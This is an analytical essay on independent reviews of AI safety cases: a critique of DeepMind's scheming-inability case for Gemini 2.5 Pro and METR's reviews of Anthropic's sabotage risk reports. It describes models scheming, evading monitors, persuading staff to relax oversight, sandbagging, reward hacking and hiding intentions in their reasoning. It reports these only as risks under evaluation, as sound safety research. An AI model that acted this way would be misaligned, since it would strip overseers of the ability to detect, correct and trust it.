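
Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. Bloomfield helped to write the review, while some of the team had never worked on a safety case. The team first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. They then examined its scope and logic, modelled the system, worked out how it could cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote counter-cases. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the confirmation bias of the people who wrote the case.

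The reviewers had limited contact with DeepMind. Phuong clarified the meaning of the top claim before they began, and DeepMind could comment on a draft near the end. The review includes no reply from DeepMind to its findings.

The reviewers found many of the doubts in their final review on the first reading, and those with more experience of AI and safety assurance found more of them. They think that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked DeepMind for what was missing. That would have saved time, which matters because the case covered only Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors over about four months. A three-month review would take up most of that period, and this one came out almost a year after the case.

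### What the reviewers found

The reviewers could not tell what DeepMind meant by "severe harm". Elsewhere, DeepMind had defined it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers therefore set their own threshold of a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use only within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

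The reviewers' model of the system has eleven components, including the prompt, memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. They say that DeepMind tested only one, the language model itself. This slightly exaggerates, because *Gemini 2.5* describes scaffolding that helped the model plan and reflect during the tests. But they are right that the other components matter. If an engineer pastes an internal security document into the prompt, the model may learn where it is running even if it could not have worked that out itself. The reviewers also argue that a model with awareness but no stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight. They therefore want DeepMind to show that the model lacks both abilities. On the earlier figures, confidence in that claim would be only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

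They judged how strongly the test results supported each claim:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the ability that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on them | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model fails those tests | Moderate |
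| The model lacks enough situational awareness to cause severe harm | Weak |

In the two most informative stealth tests, the model had to hide the evidence of a subversive act and word forbidden content so that a monitor would miss it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both. It did better when trying to steer a person towards a bad decision, succeeding about 44% of the time, but the reviewers thought this test measured persuasion more than stealth. Nine of the eleven awareness tests depended on editing a configuration file. The reviewers counted the eleven as about three separate tests, so eight sets of 50 failures are much weaker evidence than eight independent results would be.

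Two members of the team used confirmation measures to weigh this evidence. The process forced them to examine it from different angles, but they found that "the outputs were not directly useful". The numbers depended on subjective guesses, the tests overlapped, and the main disagreement was about whether the results would carry over to real use. The reviewers therefore reported only verbal ratings. They gave no confidence rating for the whole case because they thought one makes sense only after the logic is sound and the defeaters have been dealt with.

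### Whether accidents can refute a claim about scheming

One subclaim under the first premise is that humans subject to default oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled the support for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning. They offered two main counterexamples:

- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone.
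- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

In each case, an ordinary change got past ordinary controls without exceptional stealth. But both were accidents, and people who make honest mistakes have no intentions to hide, so they are weak evidence of how much stealth a saboteur needs. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold.

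Whether CrowdStrike is a fair counterexample depends on the version of the claim. The top claim in the published diagram is not limited to scheming, and the reviewers understood that DeepMind had made it broad on purpose, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. CrowdStrike is direct evidence against that assumption, but only indirect evidence against the narrower claim about scheming in Phuong and colleagues' text. A saboteur could imitate such a mistake and would have to hide the intention only until the update went out. That probably takes less skill than years of undetected sabotage, but the accident doesn't show how much.

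The reviewers also mention Société Générale without giving details, and it is probably their best example. In 2008, the French bank lost about €4.9 billion on positions that one of its traders had hidden with fictitious trades. The concealment was deliberate and the loss was well above the threshold, although the trader was presumably hoping for a profit. DeepMind could reply that this trader was unusually stealthy, but it would need to define "top human-level" stealth by something other than evading oversight, such as performance on a set of tasks. Otherwise, anyone who evaded oversight would count as a top-level deceiver, and no example could refute the premise.

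If the stealth argument fails, the case depends on the argument about situational awareness, which is also weakly supported. The reviewers found that the sources DeepMind cited show that awareness matters for safety, but not that severe harm requires it. One of those sources also describes alignment failures that need no awareness, such as reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

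### The three counter-cases

The reviewers wrote three counter-cases. A counter-case is a structured argument that the original case does not justify its conclusion. It does not have to show that the system will cause harm.

The first objection is that DeepMind's tests cannot establish that the model lacks the two abilities. It has six parts, and the reviewers think any one of them would be enough if it were strong. Some parts concern these particular tests, such as the fact that nine of them rely on configuration files, and DeepMind could respond by designing better tests. Others, such as the possibility of sandbagging, apply to any test of behaviour. The reviewers also argue that, as with other critical software, tests alone cannot demonstrate failure rates as low as one in a billion. This would defeat any critical system's safety case that relied only on tests, however good they were.

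The second counter-case is about human oversight. DeepMind did not specify who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut the model down. Reviewers get tired of false alarms and come to trust a tool that has worked well. Copies of one model can also all make the same mistake, which a thousand employees are less likely to do.

The third is that testing a product is not enough without evidence about the organisation behind it. The company may update the model after testing, or the testing software may be faulty. Managers under commercial pressure may weaken the safeguards, and the staff who run the tests may lack the right training. Other safety-critical industries require such evidence, but it doesn't really belong in a paper about a model's stealth, and DeepMind could provide it separately.

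### A deployment standard for a research paper

The reviewers were unsure whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had meant it as exploratory research, and they chose to judge it as support for a deployment decision. This makes some of their criticisms rather harsh. They fault the case for having no hazard log, no numerical risk target and no classification of how critical the system is, but few readers would expect these in a research paper about new tests.

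But DeepMind used the tests for more than research. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case, and *Gemini 2.5* includes the same tests among the evaluations that determine whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Google had defined a level of ability at which, without further precautions, it could not rule out "the model significantly undermining human control". It used the tests to conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached that level. This is a weaker claim than saying the model could not cause severe harm, but both claims depend on whether the tests measure the right abilities, so the overlap between the awareness tests matters either way.

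The reviewers describe the gaps as typical of the field. They praise DeepMind for publishing its argument and tests, and worry that public criticism could discourage other companies from doing the same.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has had much more access in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In the first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Anthropic's models to be very low but not fully negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal review and written answers to a checklist of assumptions. METR also interviewed one employee who had not seen those answers, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

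One item on the checklist was whether training had rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, since this could teach it to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An outsider with only the public report would have had little chance of discovering this. Over the whole process, the number of significant issues in METR's review fell from six to three, and minor ones from 17 to nine. METR agreed that the risk was very low.

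The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. It also disclosed that one of its covert sabotage experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the other experiments.

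METR's two major objections were that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment tests and that there was little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities. For the limit, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. But five of them had originally said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR suspected the follow-up might have pressured them.

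METR was "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the alignment tests. It still agreed that the overall risk was very low, which Assurance 2.0 would not allow if the top claim depended on that subclaim. METR also considered evidence from outside the argument, and said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is sensible for judging the risk, but nobody has that evidence when first deciding whether to release a model.

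METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), however, found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research, partly because it relied on another small staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

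Outside reviewers have had different terms of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report for August. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it made no redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. By contrast, anyone can compare the review of DeepMind's case with the published case and disagree with the review, as the CrowdStrike example shows.

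### Whether the person who signs understands the case

In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and four colleagues reused the DeepMind case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They imagined a company called RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of its product code. They considered the danger that the agent might scheme. They replaced DeepMind's argument about oversight with a new one about checking the code. One challenge to the new argument was that shutting down the agent does not affect code already in robots that customers have bought.

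The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the person who approves such a plan understands the argument for it. A good safety case used to be decent evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. That is less true when people work under time pressure and AI can write a case that looks coherent. The researchers therefore propose two more documents. An "Understanding Basis" explains why the available understanding is good enough for the decision, including whether the argument's simplifications are close enough to the truth. In a "Personal Understanding Statement", the decision-maker claims to understand that material well enough to decide, lists anything they do not understand, and says whether it matters.

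The statement is itself a small assurance case, so it needs evidence. Decision-makers have to show that they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision, and their framing of that decision. For example, an examiner could ask a RobotCorp executive what would change if the coding agent gained memory that lasted between sessions. An executive who understood the DeepMind case should notice that its awareness tests mostly ran within single sessions, so they would not show what a model could learn about its surroundings over several weeks.

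The researchers tried the method by playing different roles in the RobotCorp scenario. They found that it improved the imagined system and its safety case, but they were judging their own method. Nobody has yet taken the tests of understanding they devised, so it is unclear whether the tests can distinguish an executive who understands the case from one who has rehearsed the answers. An executive could also ask an AI model to write the personal statement, so live questioning is more useful than another document.
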